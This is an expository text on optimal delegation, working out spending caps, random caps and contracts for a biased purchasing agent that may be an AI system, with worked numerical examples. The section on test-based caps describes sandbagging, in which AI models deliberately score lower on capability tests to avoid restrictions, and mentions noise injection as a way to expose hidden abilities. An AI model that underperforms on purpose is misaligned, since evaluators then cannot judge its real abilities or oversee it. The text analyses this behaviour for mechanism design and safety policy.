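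This starting point works poorly for an agent with a very large bias. If the agent overspends by $4,000, a $10,000 cap still leaves a typical miss of about $3,425, and the firm would do better with a fixed order of $5,000. The fixed order is better once the overspend exceeds roughly $3,260, so a firm that cannot estimate the bias precisely should at least find out whether it exceeds this amount.

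### Large orders determine the level

The $8,000 figure depends on large orders being as common as small ones. Suppose instead that orders become steadily rarer as they get larger, with a density of 2(1 − θ) that falls in a straight line to zero at $10,000. The average right order is then $3,333.

Under this prior, the states above a point t exceed it by (1 − t)/3 on average, instead of (1 − t)/2. At the best cap this average excess has to equal b, so the cap starts to bind at t = 1 − 3b, and the cap itself is

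c = 1 − 2b.

For the agent that overspends by $2,000, the best cap is now $6,000, a cap that was worthless under the uniform prior. It gives a loss of about 0.0328, or a typical miss of $1,811. The $8,000 cap would leave a typical miss of $1,890 and earn only 59% of the possible gain. A cap is still the right kind of rule, because the density passes the test for gaps at every order size below $8,000, well beyond the point where the cap starts to bind.

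It might seem that the cap fell because the typical order did, but the typical order has nothing to do with it. Suppose three quarters of right orders are spread evenly between zero and $2,000, and the rest are spread evenly between $2,000 and $10,000. The average right order is only $2,250, lower than in the previous example, yet the best cap is $8,000 again. Right orders above $6,000 still average $8,000, and the condition takes no account of how many small orders lie below them. (The sharp drop in the density at $2,000 might justify a gap near there, but it does not change the condition for the upper limit.)

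The two-machine example shows the same thing. That agent overspends by $1,000, and under the uniform prior its cap would be $9,000. But the best cap was $10,000, because it reduces only the orders for two machines.

A firm therefore needs to base its limit not on a multiple of the average order but on how large the right order is, on average, in the cases where the agent would reach the limit. Such cases may be rare, so the firm may have few to learn from.

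Alonso and Matouschek show that greater uncertainty about what the firm needs, with the mean unchanged, can raise or lower the best cap. Suppose the cap is $8,000 and some of the firm's $5,500 needs become equal numbers of $4,500 and $6,500 needs. The new $6,500 needs lead to orders at the cap and lower the average need among those orders, so the cap should fall. If instead some $8,000 needs become equal numbers of $5,000 and $11,000 needs, the average need among orders at the cap rises, and so should the cap.

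If large needs are rare enough, no discretion is worthwhile. Alonso and Matouschek show this for an exponential prior cut off at 1, whose scale parameter β sets how slowly the density falls. The average excess above any point is then always less than β. If the bias is larger than β, it exceeds the average excess at every cap, so the firm gains by lowering the cap until it binds in every state. The best rule is then a fixed order at the average need. They infer that firms in booming markets, where large investments are more often justified, should delegate up to a threshold more often than firms in depressed markets.

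### When a shortage costs more than an excess

If a shortage can stop a production line, the firm should set the cap higher than squared loss implies. Suppose the squared miss counts k times as much when the order is too small. Raising the cap helps orders that fall short and harms capped orders that are too large, and under the uniform prior the two effects balance when k(1 − c)² = b². The best cap is then

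c = 1 − b/√k.

If shortages are four times as costly, the best cap for the agent that overspends by $2,000 rises from $8,000 to $9,000. If they are a hundred times as costly, it rises to $9,800. As shortages get more expensive, the cap approaches the largest justifiable order but never needs to exceed it.

Amador and Bagwell's general condition for the best cap is that the principal's average benefit from a slightly higher action, across the cases where the cap binds, is zero. In their model of tariffs, at the best ceiling, the harm that a slightly higher tariff does abroad equals the average amount by which political pressure exceeds the level at which the ceiling starts to bind, both measured in the same units of welfare. To set the ceiling this way, negotiators need to estimate how strong the pressure will be in years when a government would want a tariff above it. Pressure in years when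 the tariff would be below the ceiling anyway does not affect the calculation.

The condition also covers an agent whose padding grows with the order. If the agent adds 25% to every order instead of a flat $2,000, it reaches the cap when the right order is 80% of the cap. Under the uniform prior, the condition becomes c = (1 + 0.8c)/2, so the best cap is about $8,333. This is higher than the best cap for the agent that adds a flat $2,000, even though this agent would add $2,500 to a $10,000 order. The average excess has to match the padding at the point where the cap starts to bind, which is only about $1,670 for this agent.

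## Setting the cap when the agent's bias is unknown

The firm could work out its $8,000 cap only because it knew the agent pads every order by $2,000. A firm that has just hired a buyer, or moved to a new version of an AI system, has no record from which to estimate the padding. Bergemann and colleagues study a principal in this position, which has only a probability distribution over the bias b. The bias is never negative, and the rest of their model matches the purchasing example.

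### One cap for every possible agent

Suppose the agent pads its orders by either $1,000 or $3,000, with equal chance. If the firm knew which, it would set a cap of $9,000 for the lighter padder or $7,000 for the heavier one. Otherwise it must choose one cap for both. The heavier padder counts for more in that choice because it reaches the cap more often and exceeds the right amount by more when it does.

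For a known bias b, the slope of the loss was b² − (1 − c)². At the best common cap, this slope averages zero over the possible biases, so

c = 1 − √E[b²] = 1 − √(mean bias² + variance).

In the example, E[b²] is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, so the cap is about 0.776, or $7,764. The loss is 0.0332, compared with 0.05 under full discretion. If the firm knew each agent's bias and set each agent's cap accordingly, the loss would be 0.0313. A single cap therefore achieves 90% of the reduction in loss that individual caps would.

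The $8,000 cap that suits the average bias would have done almost as well here, with a loss of 0.0333. The difference is larger when a heavy bias is rare. Suppose nine agents in ten add nothing and one in ten adds $5,000. The average bias is $500, which would give a cap of $9,500, but the root mean square is about $1,580, so the best cap is about $8,420. That cap nearly halves the loss from the heavily biased agent, from 0.25 to 0.128, and causes a loss of only about 0.0013 when the agent is unbiased. A firm with records of several earlier agents should therefore set the cap using the root mean square of their biases rather than the average.

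The formula holds if no possible bias is larger than the cap it produces. An agent that pads by more than the cap wants more than the cap even when the right order is zero, so it always orders the full cap and the exact size of its bias no longer matters. The formula still includes the whole bias, so it sets the cap too low. If one agent in ten added $9,000 and the others nothing, the formula would give about $7,150, while the best common cap is about $7,600.

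It also relies on the uniform prior. Under the earlier prior, where orders become steadily rarer as they get larger, an agent known to add $2,000 should have a cap of $6,000. If it might add either $1,000 or $3,000, the best single cap is about $5,410. Doubt about the bias therefore lowers the cap by almost $600, compared with less than $240 under the uniform prior.

### Why a menu of limits does not help

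The firm could offer several permission sets instead of one cap and let the agent choose among them before it sees the state. A choice between a $9,000 cap and a $7,000 cap would achieve nothing, because every agent would take the $9,000. The firm would have to attach a condition to the higher cap that deters only the agent that pads more.

Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, shows that a gap can do this when a miss counts in proportion to its size instead of its square. Take a case modelled on Tanner's, in which the agent pads by $1,000 or $4,000 with equal chance and the best single cap is $7,500. The firm could offer these two sets instead:

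- any order up to $4,000, or from $6,000 to $7,500
- any order from $4,000 to $7,400

An agent that pads by $4,000 never wants less than $4,000, so the floor in the second set costs it nothing, and it gives up $100 at the top to avoid the gap. An agent that pads by $1,000 often wants a small order and picks the first set. The firm has now lowered the cap on the heavier padder. The gap costs it nothing, because the orders that move up and the orders that move down cancel out when misses are not squared. (This particular menu saves only about $7 an order.)

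With squared losses, the two effects of a gap do not cancel, as the calculation with 2d² showed, and the menu's benefit no longer justifies the loss it causes. Tanner proves that one cap is at least as good as any menu if the loss grows with the square of the miss or with a higher power. With a lower power, and with every possible bias below 1/2, the best menu always contains a set with a gap. Squared loss is the borderline case, so a firm that minds a $4,000 miss only twice as much as a $2,000 miss cannot rely on the result for one cap. Tanner also reports that Kováč and Krähmer (2016) found that menus and gaps can be best when agents differ in what they know about the state as they choose from the menu.

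Bergemann and colleagues prove the squared-loss result for any distribution of biases that meets their condition, and the proof shows why a menu fails. It begins with an arbitrary menu from which each agent picks the set meant for it. For an agent with bias b, let A be its own expected loss from its set, and let A′ be the rate at which this loss would grow if the agent were slightly more biased. The firm's miss is always the agent's own miss plus b. Squaring and averaging gives the firm's loss as

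A − bA′ + b².

Next, replace each set with the cap that leaves its agent equally well off, so that A stays the same. Among sets that give an agent the same loss, a cap has the highest A′, because it constrains the agent only when the agent wants a large order, and a larger bias makes that happen more often. By the formula, the firm loses nothing from the replacement.

A more biased agent likes a less biased agent's replacement cap no better than the set it replaced. It prefers its own set to that set, so its own replacement cap must be at least as high. Replacement caps therefore rise with the bias, while the firm's preferred caps, 1 − b, fall until they reach 1/2, so some single level lies between the two for every agent. Moving every agent's cap to that level brings it closer to the firm's preferred cap for that agent, so one cap does at least as well as the menu.

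### Less bias or less doubt

A developer can make an agent easier to delegate to by lowering its average bias or by making its bias more predictable. Bergemann and colleagues call the first "mean alignment" and the second "interpretability", which they measure by the variance of the bias.

The cap depends only on the sum of the squared mean and the variance of the agent's bias. An agent that always adds $2,236 therefore gets the same cap as one that is equally likely to add $1,000 or $3,000.

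Under a cap, lowering an agent's average bias reduces the loss more if the bias is also made predictable, and vice versa. Replacing an agent that adds either $1,000 or $3,000 with one that always adds $2,000 cuts the loss under the best cap from 0.0332 to 0.0293, a reduction of 0.0039. Replacing an agent that adds either nothing or $2,000 with one that always adds $1,000 cuts it from 0.0154 to 0.0087, a reduction of 0.0068. Both changes remove the same variance, and under full discretion each would reduce the loss by 0.01. The second change reduces the loss more under a cap because a less biased agent has a looser cap, which leaves more room for an unpredictable bias to do harm.

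For distributions that are symmetric around their mean, a small increase in variance changes the loss at a rate of

cap − 2 × mean bias.

This can be negative. An agent that always adds $4,000 gives a loss of 0.0747 under its best cap. An agent that adds $3,000 or $5,000 with equal probability gives a loss of only 0.0726 under its best cap, even though it would do worse than the first agent under full discretion. The cap already prevents much of the harm from an extra $1,000 of bias, while an agent with $1,000 less bias uses all its discretion better.

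A developer who expects a cap may therefore train the agent differently. In one numerical case, Bergemann and colleagues consider a range of training methods in which a lower average bias comes with a wider spread. If the user will give the agent full discretion, the best method leaves an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. If the user will instead set the best cap, the developer does best with a method that leaves an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

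These comparisons are between agents with different biases, so they do not give the value of investigating an agent the firm already has. If the firm investigates an agent that adds $1,000 or $3,000, it does not turn it into one that adds $2,000. It finds out which of the two it has and sets the cap to match, which lowers the expected loss from 0.0332 to 0.0313. The same formulas give the value of such an investigation as

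(2/3) × (E[b³] − E[b²]^(3/2)),

which is never negative. For a given symmetric spread it also rises with the average bias. Finding out the bias is worth about 0.0019 for the agent that adds $1,000 or $3,000 but only 0.0008 for the one that adds nothing or $2,000. A developer gains more from making a bias predictable if the bias is small, but a firm gains more from an audit if it expects the bias to be large.

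### Making the cap depend on a test

The firm cannot find out the agent's bias by asking, because a heavily biased agent can give the same answers as an unbiased one. An agent can also fail a test of ability on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot pass one without the ability. Bergemann and colleagues use this asymmetry to let the cap depend on the agent's test score.

In their model, agents differ in capability, m, which is the highest action they are able to take. For a purchasing agent, m could be the largest order it can manage, if bigger orders involve tenders and customs forms that defeat some systems. The firm knows how bias varies with capability but not the capability of the agent in front of it. If it knew m, it would set the cap at

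min(m, 1 − b),

since a cap above the agent's ability has no effect.

The firm can use this schedule only if the cap never falls as the score rises. If a score of 0.8 earned a higher cap than 0.9, an agent capable of 0.9 would aim for 0.8. When the cap never falls, no agent gains by underperforming. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models deliberately scored lower after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that this behaviour can arise without any understanding of the situation, because if developers retrain or remove the systems they catch misbehaving, those that misbehave only when unobserved are more likely to survive.

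Suppose capability m is uniform between 0.5 and 1, and more capable agents are less biased, with bias b = 0.5 − 0.4m falling from $3,000 for the weakest agent to $1,000 for the strongest. The ideal cap is then min(m, 0.5 + 0.4m). Agents that can manage no more than $8,333 are limited only by their own ability, and above that the cap rises to $9,000. Because the cap rises with capability over the whole range, no agent wants to hide its ability, and the test works as well as knowing each agent's capability.

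Now suppose that more capable agents are more biased, with b = 0.4m − 0.1. The ideal cap rises to about $7,860 for an agent with m = 0.786 and then falls to $7,000 for the most capable. The most capable agent could gain $860 by scoring 0.786. Since the firm would like the cap to fall over this range but cannot let it, the best it can do is keep the cap flat. It sets one cap for everyone, at the level where

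cap = 1 − √E[b² | m > cap].

This is the earlier formula applied only to agents that can exceed the cap. It gives about 0.749, or $7,490, and the test adds nothing.

Mixed cases call for an averaging procedure, which economists call ironing:

1. Square the bias at each level of capability.
2. Find the schedule closest to these squares, by least squares, that never rises with capability and is never below (1 − m)². Where the squares rise, this replaces them with their average over a range wide enough to remove the rise.
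3. Subtract the square root of the result from 1 to get the cap.

The lower bound in the second step keeps the cap from exceeding the agent's ability. In one of the profiles that Bergemann and colleagues use, the bias rises from $800 at m = 0.5 to $4,800 at m = 0.75 and falls back to $800 at m = 1. With capability again uniform, agents with m below about 0.57 are limited by their own ability. The procedure gives agents between 0.57 and 0.84 the same cap of about $5,690, and above that range the cap rises to $9,200. A very capable agent can prove that it is not one of the heavily biased agents in the middle, so it gets more discretion.

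Without a cap, only their own ability limits agents. Bergemann and colleagues show which schedule of caps is best, but how much testing helps depends on the case. The table gives the loss for these three examples.

| How bias changes with capability | No cap | Best common cap | Best cap by test score | Capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from $3,000 to $1,000 | 0.0329 | 0.0328 | 0.0328 | 0.0328 |
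| Rises from $1,000 to $3,000 | 0.0396 | 0.0371 | 0.0371 | 0.0370 |
| Rises from $800 to $4,800, then falls to $800 | 0.0743 | 0.0666 | 0.0644 | 0.0640 |

In the first case, the test works perfectly but makes little difference, because the agents that most need a cap are too weak to place large orders. In the second case, sandbagging makes the test useless, but the firm loses only 0.0001 as a result. Testing is worthwhile only in the third case, where it gives the firm most of the benefit of knowing the agent's capability.

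A firm would rarely know how bias varies with capability as precisely as the model assumes. If agents with the same score differ in bias, the firm can use their average squared bias in the first step, as long as no possible bias exceeds the cap. Getting the direction of the relationship wrong is more serious. If the firm expects bias to fall with capability when it rises, the loss is 0.0384 instead of 0.0371, which removes more than half of the benefit of capping. If the firm expects bias to rise when it falls, its $7,490 cap gives a loss of 0.0338, which is worse than having no cap.

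Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that make a model's release depend on its measured capabilities, with stricter requirements for more capable models. If a low score leads to more access, a model can gain by underperforming, so stricter limits for higher scores work only if testers can detect deliberate failure. It may help to inject a small amount of noise into the model and see whether hidden abilities appear, a technique Bergemann and colleagues mention.

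### Other gaps in the firm's knowledge

So far we have assumed that the agent always takes the permitted amount nearest to its favourite. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) drops this assumption. In the paper, the principal knows which action the agent likes best in each state, but not how the agent chooses among the alternatives when that action is forbidden. The principal judges each set of permitted actions by the worst choice the agent might make from it.

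With a single scale of actions, an interval is then best whatever the prior. If the agent's favourite amount lies in a gap between permitted amounts, the agent may choose either end of the gap, and the firm must plan for the worse one. If the firm fills the gap, the agent chooses its favourite, which lies between the ends and so is no worse for the firm than the worse end.

This strengthens the case for a cap over the short list in the two-machine example. Permitting only $5,000 and $10,000 worked because an agent that wanted to spend $6,000 would settle for $5,000. If the agent might buy a second machine instead, the list could cost the firm far more than the $1,000 of extras it was meant to prevent.

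The result for a single scale does not hold for agents that make several kinds of decision at once. In an earlier presentation of the same work, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) give an example with two decisions, in which the state is a point on a disc. The agent wants to go from the centre to that point, and the principal wants to go only a fraction λ of the way. If the agent always takes the nearest permitted action and all points are equally likely, the best permission set is a smaller disc with a radius of λ/(2 − λ) times the original. If the principal does not know how the agent chooses among second-best actions, the best rule gives the agent full discretion when λ is above 1/2 and none when it is below.

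With λ = 0.8, for instance, doubt about the agent's preferences widens the best permission set from a disc of radius 2/3 to the whole disc, whereas doubt about the bias made the purchasing cap tighter. A partial restriction can do more harm than none, because an agent whose favourite action is forbidden may instead choose one on the edge of the permitted area that suits the principal even less.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that agrees with the principal about most decisions, because restricting it where they disagree may disturb its choices where they agree. Alonso and colleagues show that, with squared losses and all states equally likely, the principal should impose no limits if the two agree on more than twelve decisions for every one on which they disagree. A spending cap could have this side effect if an agent responded to it by ordering lower quality. A firm should therefore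 check what else an agent can change when it reaches its limit.

The direction of the bias may also be unknown. Laussel and Long (2019) study voters who write a constitution before they know what policy a future politician will prefer. They find that the constitution should set both a floor and a cap, and that the range between them should be wider when the state of the world is more uncertain. A purchasing agent that might spend either too little or too much would likewise need a minimum order as well as a maximum.

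A firm might know only the largest bias its agent could have. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal in this position that also doesn't know how often each state occurs and wants to minimise its expected loss in the worst state. The principal should use the rule it would choose if it knew the agent had the largest possible bias, even if the bias depends on the state in some unknown way. This is more cautious than the root-mean-square formula, which gives a large bias less weight if it is unlikely. The rule is a lottery over permission sets with a gap, rather than a cap.

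### Whether to delegate at all

In the purchasing model, a firm that can set a cap has little reason to refuse to delegate. A $5,000 cap cannot do worse than a fixed order of $5,000. The agent orders less than $5,000 only when the right order is even smaller, so its choice is always at least as close to the right amount as $5,000 would be. This assumes that the agent sees the state perfectly, or at least knows when it does not.

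Poor information is a separate source of loss that a cap does little to correct. Suppose an agent with a $2,000 bias sees the right order four times in five. Otherwise it knows only the prior and orders $7,000, the average need plus $2,000, which is within its $8,000 cap. The loss rises from 0.029 to 0.048, and about half of the total comes from these uninformed orders. An agent that is confidently wrong could do worse, because it might also order far too little.

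In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) say that before delegating to an AI system, a principal should consider its accuracy, the alignment of its values, and its reach, meaning the options available to it. The principal may be uncertain about all three.

They find that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if learning exactly what the agent believes and values would lead the principal to share its preference between every pair of options. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In their example, the principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. The agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, and the principal is sure that it will rain in the first case and stay dry in the second. The principal should let this agent decide on any bet about rain, even though it thinks the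 agent is far too cautious and would sometimes overrule it after hearing the agent's estimate.

A purchasing limit confines delegation to one kind of decision, so a principal can delegate under it even to an agent whose bias would rule out wider authority. But an agent with more options also faces different problems, so Herrmann and colleagues compare the decisions the principal would face alone with those the agent would face, instead of assuming they are the same. An AI purchasing system might negotiate with hundreds of suppliers at once, or commit the firm to contracts that a human buyer would never have come across. A cap based on the human buyer's records would then rest on the wrong prior.

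## Setting the cap when the mix of cases is unknown

A firm entering a new market may know its agent's habits well but have no idea how often it will need large orders. The formulas so far for setting a cap all require a prior over right orders, so this firm can't use them. It can instead compare rules by their guarantees and prefer the rule with the lowest. A rule's guarantee is the largest expected loss that any mix of cases could produce under it.

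### What a fixed cap can guarantee

If the firm knows only that right orders lie between $0 and $10,000, the worst mix is the worst single case repeated. Under an $8,000 cap, the agent that adds $2,000 never overspends or falls short by more than $2,000, so the guarantee is 0.04. Full discretion and every cap from $8,000 to $12,000 give the same guarantee.

He and colleagues prove that no other fixed permission set does better unless the bias is above 1/2. If the set contains the agent's favourite amount in some state, the loss in that state is b². If it contains none of the agent's favourites, the agent either places the same order in every state or sometimes overspends by more than b. The best single order is $5,000, which can miss by $5,000, a loss of 1/4. The lowest worst-case loss that any set can guarantee is therefore the smaller of b² and 1/4.

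By this standard, no cap improves on full discretion, but a cap of 1 − b does equally well. This is also the best cap if all order sizes are equally likely, so a firm can act on that rough guess and still have the same guarantee as under full discretion. A lower cap weakens the guarantee.

Knowing the average right order, μ, can help. Suppose an opponent picks the mix of cases to do the most harm, but has to keep the average at μ. If the cap is μ + b or higher, the opponent makes every right order equal to the average, the cap never binds, and the loss is b². If the cap is 1 − b or lower, the opponent mixes orders of zero with orders of $10,000, and the loss is at least b². Only a cap between these two levels improves on full discretion, so μ has to be greater than 1 − 2b. The best cap is then halfway between them, at

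c = (1 + μ)/2.

For example, if right orders average $8,000 and the agent adds $2,000 to each, the best cap is $9,000. In the worst mix, two thirds of right orders are $7,000 and one third are $10,000, and the loss is 0.03, compared with 0.04 under full discretion. If right orders average $6,000 or less, no fixed cap guarantees a smaller loss than full discretion.

Jia derives this level but measures caps on the agent's scale, which makes them lower by b. The derivation relies on Hu and Li's *Robust Delegation: A Convexification Approach* (2023). According to Jia, that paper showed that when only the average is known, the best fixed permission set can be taken to be an interval.

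### Drawing the cap at random

The opponent's attack depends on knowing the cap, so the firm can defend itself by drawing the cap at random, telling the agent the result, and letting it order any amount up to that limit. Jia proves that if b is less than μ, such a lottery has a better guarantee than any fixed cap. It is also the best incentive-compatible rule, even when the alternatives include rules that assign each request its own lottery over orders.

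The chance that the cap is c or lower is

½ × e^(−(1 − c)/b), for c from μ up to just below 1,

and in the remaining half of draws the cap is exactly 1. Suppose right orders average $5,000 and the agent adds $2,500, so μ = 0.5 and b = 0.25. Half the time the cap is $10,000. About 7% of the time it is $5,000, and otherwise it falls somewhere in between, more often near the top. The worst expected loss is

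b² × (1 − e^(−(1 − μ)/b)),

or 0.0540, compared with 0.0625 for the best fixed cap. If the firm knew that all order sizes were equally likely, a $7,500 cap would give 0.0417.

A more biased agent faces lower caps on average, but the range of possible caps stays the same. A higher average need raises the bottom of the range and leaves the rest of the lottery unchanged.

### Why no mix of cases does worse

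The proof pairs the lottery with a worst mix of cases and shows that neither the firm nor its opponent could gain by changing its choice.

In the worst mix for this example, no right order is below $2,500. The density falls exponentially from $2,500 to $7,500, at the limiting rate from the test for gaps, and the remaining 13.5% of right orders are exactly $10,000. As with the similar prior from McGovern and colleagues, a range of caps gives the same loss, here from $5,000 to $10,000. At a cap of $5,000, the agent always wants at least that much, so every order is $5,000 and the loss is the variance of right orders, 0.0540. Jia shows that no rule of any kind achieves a lower loss against this mix.

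With the lottery, the opponent cannot raise the expected loss above 0.0540 by choosing a different mix of cases with an average of $5,000. The expected loss is 0.0625 when the right order is $2,500 and falls in a straight line to 0.0456 at $7,500. The loss at $10,000, 0.0371, is on the same line. Because the loss is linear across these cases, every mix of them with an average of $5,000 gives 0.0540. All other cases lie below the line, so including them while keeping the same average only reduces the loss.

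This straight-line requirement produces the exponential formula. At each level, the density of caps must equal the chance of a cap at or below that level, divided by b, and only an exponential curve has that property.

Choosing the cap by lottery protects a firm only against being wrong about the mix of cases. If the firm knew the mix, the lottery wouldn't help, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from fixed caps and can't be lower than the smallest of them.

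The firm can guarantee a smaller worst loss if it knows more about the mix of cases. Suppose it knows that right orders are no more spread out than a uniform distribution with the same average (formally, that the true distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the uniform one). Jia shows that a random cap is still best, and the formulas put it between $5,000 and about $8,980, with a worst loss of 0.0505.

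The answer is different if the firm is sure of the mix of cases but not of how much the agent learns about each one. The worst possibility is then that the agent learns nothing. Jia finds that, in that case, a fixed order equal to the average need has the best guarantee. A cap at the average need has the same guarantee and lets an informed agent order less.

### A default and a gap when even the average is unknown

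When the average need is unknown, the opponent can make low states as common as it likes. Random caps work poorly in those states, because an agent that needs nothing still orders its full padding unless the cap stops it. Jia shows that pure random caps are no longer the best rule once the average need is below the bias. The most harmful average is always below the bias.

He and colleagues first show that choosing the rule at random still helps. In their example b is 1/2, so the agent adds $5,000, and the best fixed rule guarantees only 1/4. The firm instead orders $2,500 with probability 1/3, and with probability 2/3 lets the agent choose any amount from $5,000 to $10,000.

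| Right order | Loss with the fixed $2,500 order | Loss with the agent's choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| $2,500 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1667 |
| $5,000 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| $7,500 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 |
| $10,000 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.1875 |

The worst expected loss falls from 1/4 to 3/16. (This agent never wants less than $5,000, so the fixed order works like a $2,500 cap, and the whole rule is still a random cap.)

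The best rule has another shape. One default amount, a₀, is always available. The amounts just above it are always forbidden. Beyond this gap the agent sometimes gets a range to choose from, and the firm draws both ends of the range at random. The default is

a₀ = b × (1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

and the worst expected loss is a₀². For b = 0.5 the default is about $4,080, the gap runs to $5,920, and the loss is 0.1665. For b = 0.25 the default is about $2,438, the gap is only $124 wide, and the loss is 0.0594, compared with 0.0625 under the best fixed rule.

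The gap exists because of the lowest state, where the right order is zero. In that state the agent would like to order b, and the firm wants to hold it to the slightly smaller a₀. The agent will choose a₀ only if no permitted amount is closer to b, so the firm has to forbid everything between a₀ and 2b − a₀, which is as far above b as a₀ is below it. A cap cannot do this, because any cap that allows a₀ and some much larger amount also allows b.

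At higher states the firm wants orders to respond to need without giving the agent all its padding. If larger requests simply led to larger orders, the agent would overstate its need, so they also have to carry more risk. That risk costs the firm something too. The best rule therefore stops responding once the right order reaches 1 − b, and treats all larger needs alike, with an average order of 1 − b/2. Below that point it keeps the expected loss constant. Working backwards, the average order when the right order is θ must be

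θ + b − (b/2) × e^((θ − 1 + b)/b).

At θ = 0 this equals a₀ with certainty, so the loss is a₀². McGovern and colleagues independently reached the same guarantee using a separate lottery over orders for each stated need. The two teams later merged their papers.

A random cap is again the best choice if the padding is small for small orders and grows with need, as when an agent adds 25% to every order. Full discretion lets this agent overspend by as much as $2,500, while a fixed cap of about $8,333 limits every miss to $1,667. Under the best rule from He and colleagues, the firm draws a cap at random between about $7,370 and $10,000, which lowers the worst typical miss to $1,474. For this agent, a fixed cap already provides most of the protection.

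### Lotteries over limits in practice

Jia concedes that literal lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, but notes that banks have randomised extensions of credit lines in large field experiments, and suggests randomised spending allowances or a public lottery over approval ceilings. Giving different limits to comparable units can have the same effect. A firm with 100 similar branches could give 50 of them a $10,000 limit, seven a $5,000 limit, and the rest something in between. Its average loss would be roughly the same as under the lottery, without drawing a new cap for each order. The assignment must be unrelated to each branch's needs, and a manager with a $5,000 limit may reasonably ask why the branch next door has twice as much.

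The default-and-gap rule can also take a more familiar form, as He and colleagues show. The firm announces the bottom of the range first and lets the agent either keep that default or apply for more, and a second draw decides whether the application succeeds. They compare this with companies that keep investment at a routine level until a project clears a hurdle, and suggest that it could explain why capital spending clusters at very low and fairly high levels. The resemblance is weak evidence for the theory, because fixed costs of investing could produce the same clusters and companies normally approve projects by examining them rather than by a draw.

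The exact rule would also be hard to defend to an auditor. He and colleagues' construction for b = 0.5 gives the agent a range in about 54% of draws. In about one draw in nine, the range starts above $10,000, so the agent must choose between the default and an amount that no state of demand could justify.

The benefit depends heavily on the bias. The table shows the typical miss in the worst mix of cases. Where the firm knows the average right order, that average is $5,000.

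| Overspend | Average known, best fixed cap | Average known, random cap | Nothing known, best fixed rule | Nothing known, default and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $997 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,916 | $2,000 | $1,982 |
| $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,325 | $2,500 | $2,438 |
| $4,000 | $3,708 | $3,379 | $4,000 | $3,554 |

With a $1,000 bias, the random cap improves the guarantee by about $3, which is too little to justify a firm running a lottery. The default-and-gap rule improves the guarantee by six cents.

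Even at $2,500, the case for the random cap is doubtful. If all order sizes are equally likely, the random cap gives a loss of 0.0504, while a fixed $7,500 cap gives 0.0417. The firm would accept an extra loss of 0.0087 with that ordinary mix to reduce its loss by 0.0085 with the worst one. In the worst mix, orders become exponentially rarer as their size increases, disappear over a quarter of the range, and then cluster at the top. A firm with even a vague idea of its orders could probably rule out such a peculiar mix.

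The guarantee also holds only on average over draws. A firm that draws a $5,000 cap can fall $5,000 short of a $10,000 need, and it will be tempted to draw again. The agent will also want a new draw when its order is refused, and if resubmitting gets it one, the low caps stop restraining it.

All these rules assume that the firm knows the largest order it could need, even if it doesn't know how often it will need it. McGovern and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Carrasco and Moreira in which the state has no upper limit, so full discretion is the best rule. Any cap could leave a firm with no largest order short by an unlimited amount. For a firm that does know its largest order, a fixed cap no lower than that amount minus the agent's padding is usually enough. A lottery is worth considering only when the padding is a large share of the largest order and the firm has many comparable units to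 spread the draws across.

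## Comparing the cap with a full contract

A firm that uses a cap gives up the graded rewards of a full contract. How much it loses depends on what the rewards cost, how well the firm knows its agent and who sets the rewards.

### How a reward cancels a known bias

Suppose the firm charges the agent in proportion to the size of the order, through a reward of −2b·a. The agent then maximises

−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba,

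which equals −(a − θ)² plus terms that its choice of a does not affect. It therefore orders exactly the right amount in every state, and the firm's loss is zero. The firm needs to know the bias but not the prior.

The best cap leaves a loss of b² − (4/3)b³. It removes only a fraction 4b/3 of the loss under full discretion, or 27% for the agent that overspends by $2,000. Unlike the charge, which corrects every order, a cap corrects only those near the top of the range.

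Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewarding an AI system need not cost money, because a developer can raise or lower a number during training. A cap is a poor substitute for the charge when the developer knows the bias.

Rewards can sometimes correct even a bias that nobody has measured. In another example from the same paper, two agents have biases in opposite directions, and each order should match the state. The designer knows how one bias determines the other but not the size of either. Each agent's reward depends on the difference between the two orders, which in equilibrium reveals both biases, so the rewards can correct them. If one agent would overspend by $2,000 and the other underspend by $2,000, a suitable schedule leaves each with an error of $200, and a finer schedule makes the error as small as the designer likes. The method fails if the two biases can vary independently,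 and how to link rewards in that case is an open problem.

### When payments cost money

A firm has to spend money to reward a human buyer. *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) adds payments to a model otherwise much like the purchasing example. The principal can pay the agent but cannot fine it, and each dollar paid lowers the principal's payoff by a dollar.

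To turn the charge into a bonus that is never negative, the firm would have to pay the buyer 2b(1 − a), which falls from 2b for ordering nothing to zero for ordering $10,000. With all order sizes equally likely, the average bonus is b. For the agent that overspends by $2,000, the average bonus is 0.2, five times the 0.04 that the overspending costs, so the firm would do better to accept the overspending.

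Krishna and Morgan show that a contract can always align the agent fully, but that the best contract never does, even if the principal can commit to both the payments and the decisions. It aligns the agent only in part. In the purchasing example, the best contract is the usual cap of 1 − b plus a small bonus scheme for when the firm needs little. When the right order is below b, the agent orders (b + 3θ)/2 instead of θ + b and receives a bonus of ¾(b − θ)². If the firm needs nothing, for example, the agent orders $1,000 instead of $2,000. The total cost, including bonuses, is b² − (3/2)b³ for a bias of up to 1/3.

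| Overspend | Full discretion | Best cap | Best contract with costly payments | Reward that costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0085 | 0 |
| $2,000 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0280 | 0 |
| $3,000 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0495 | 0 |

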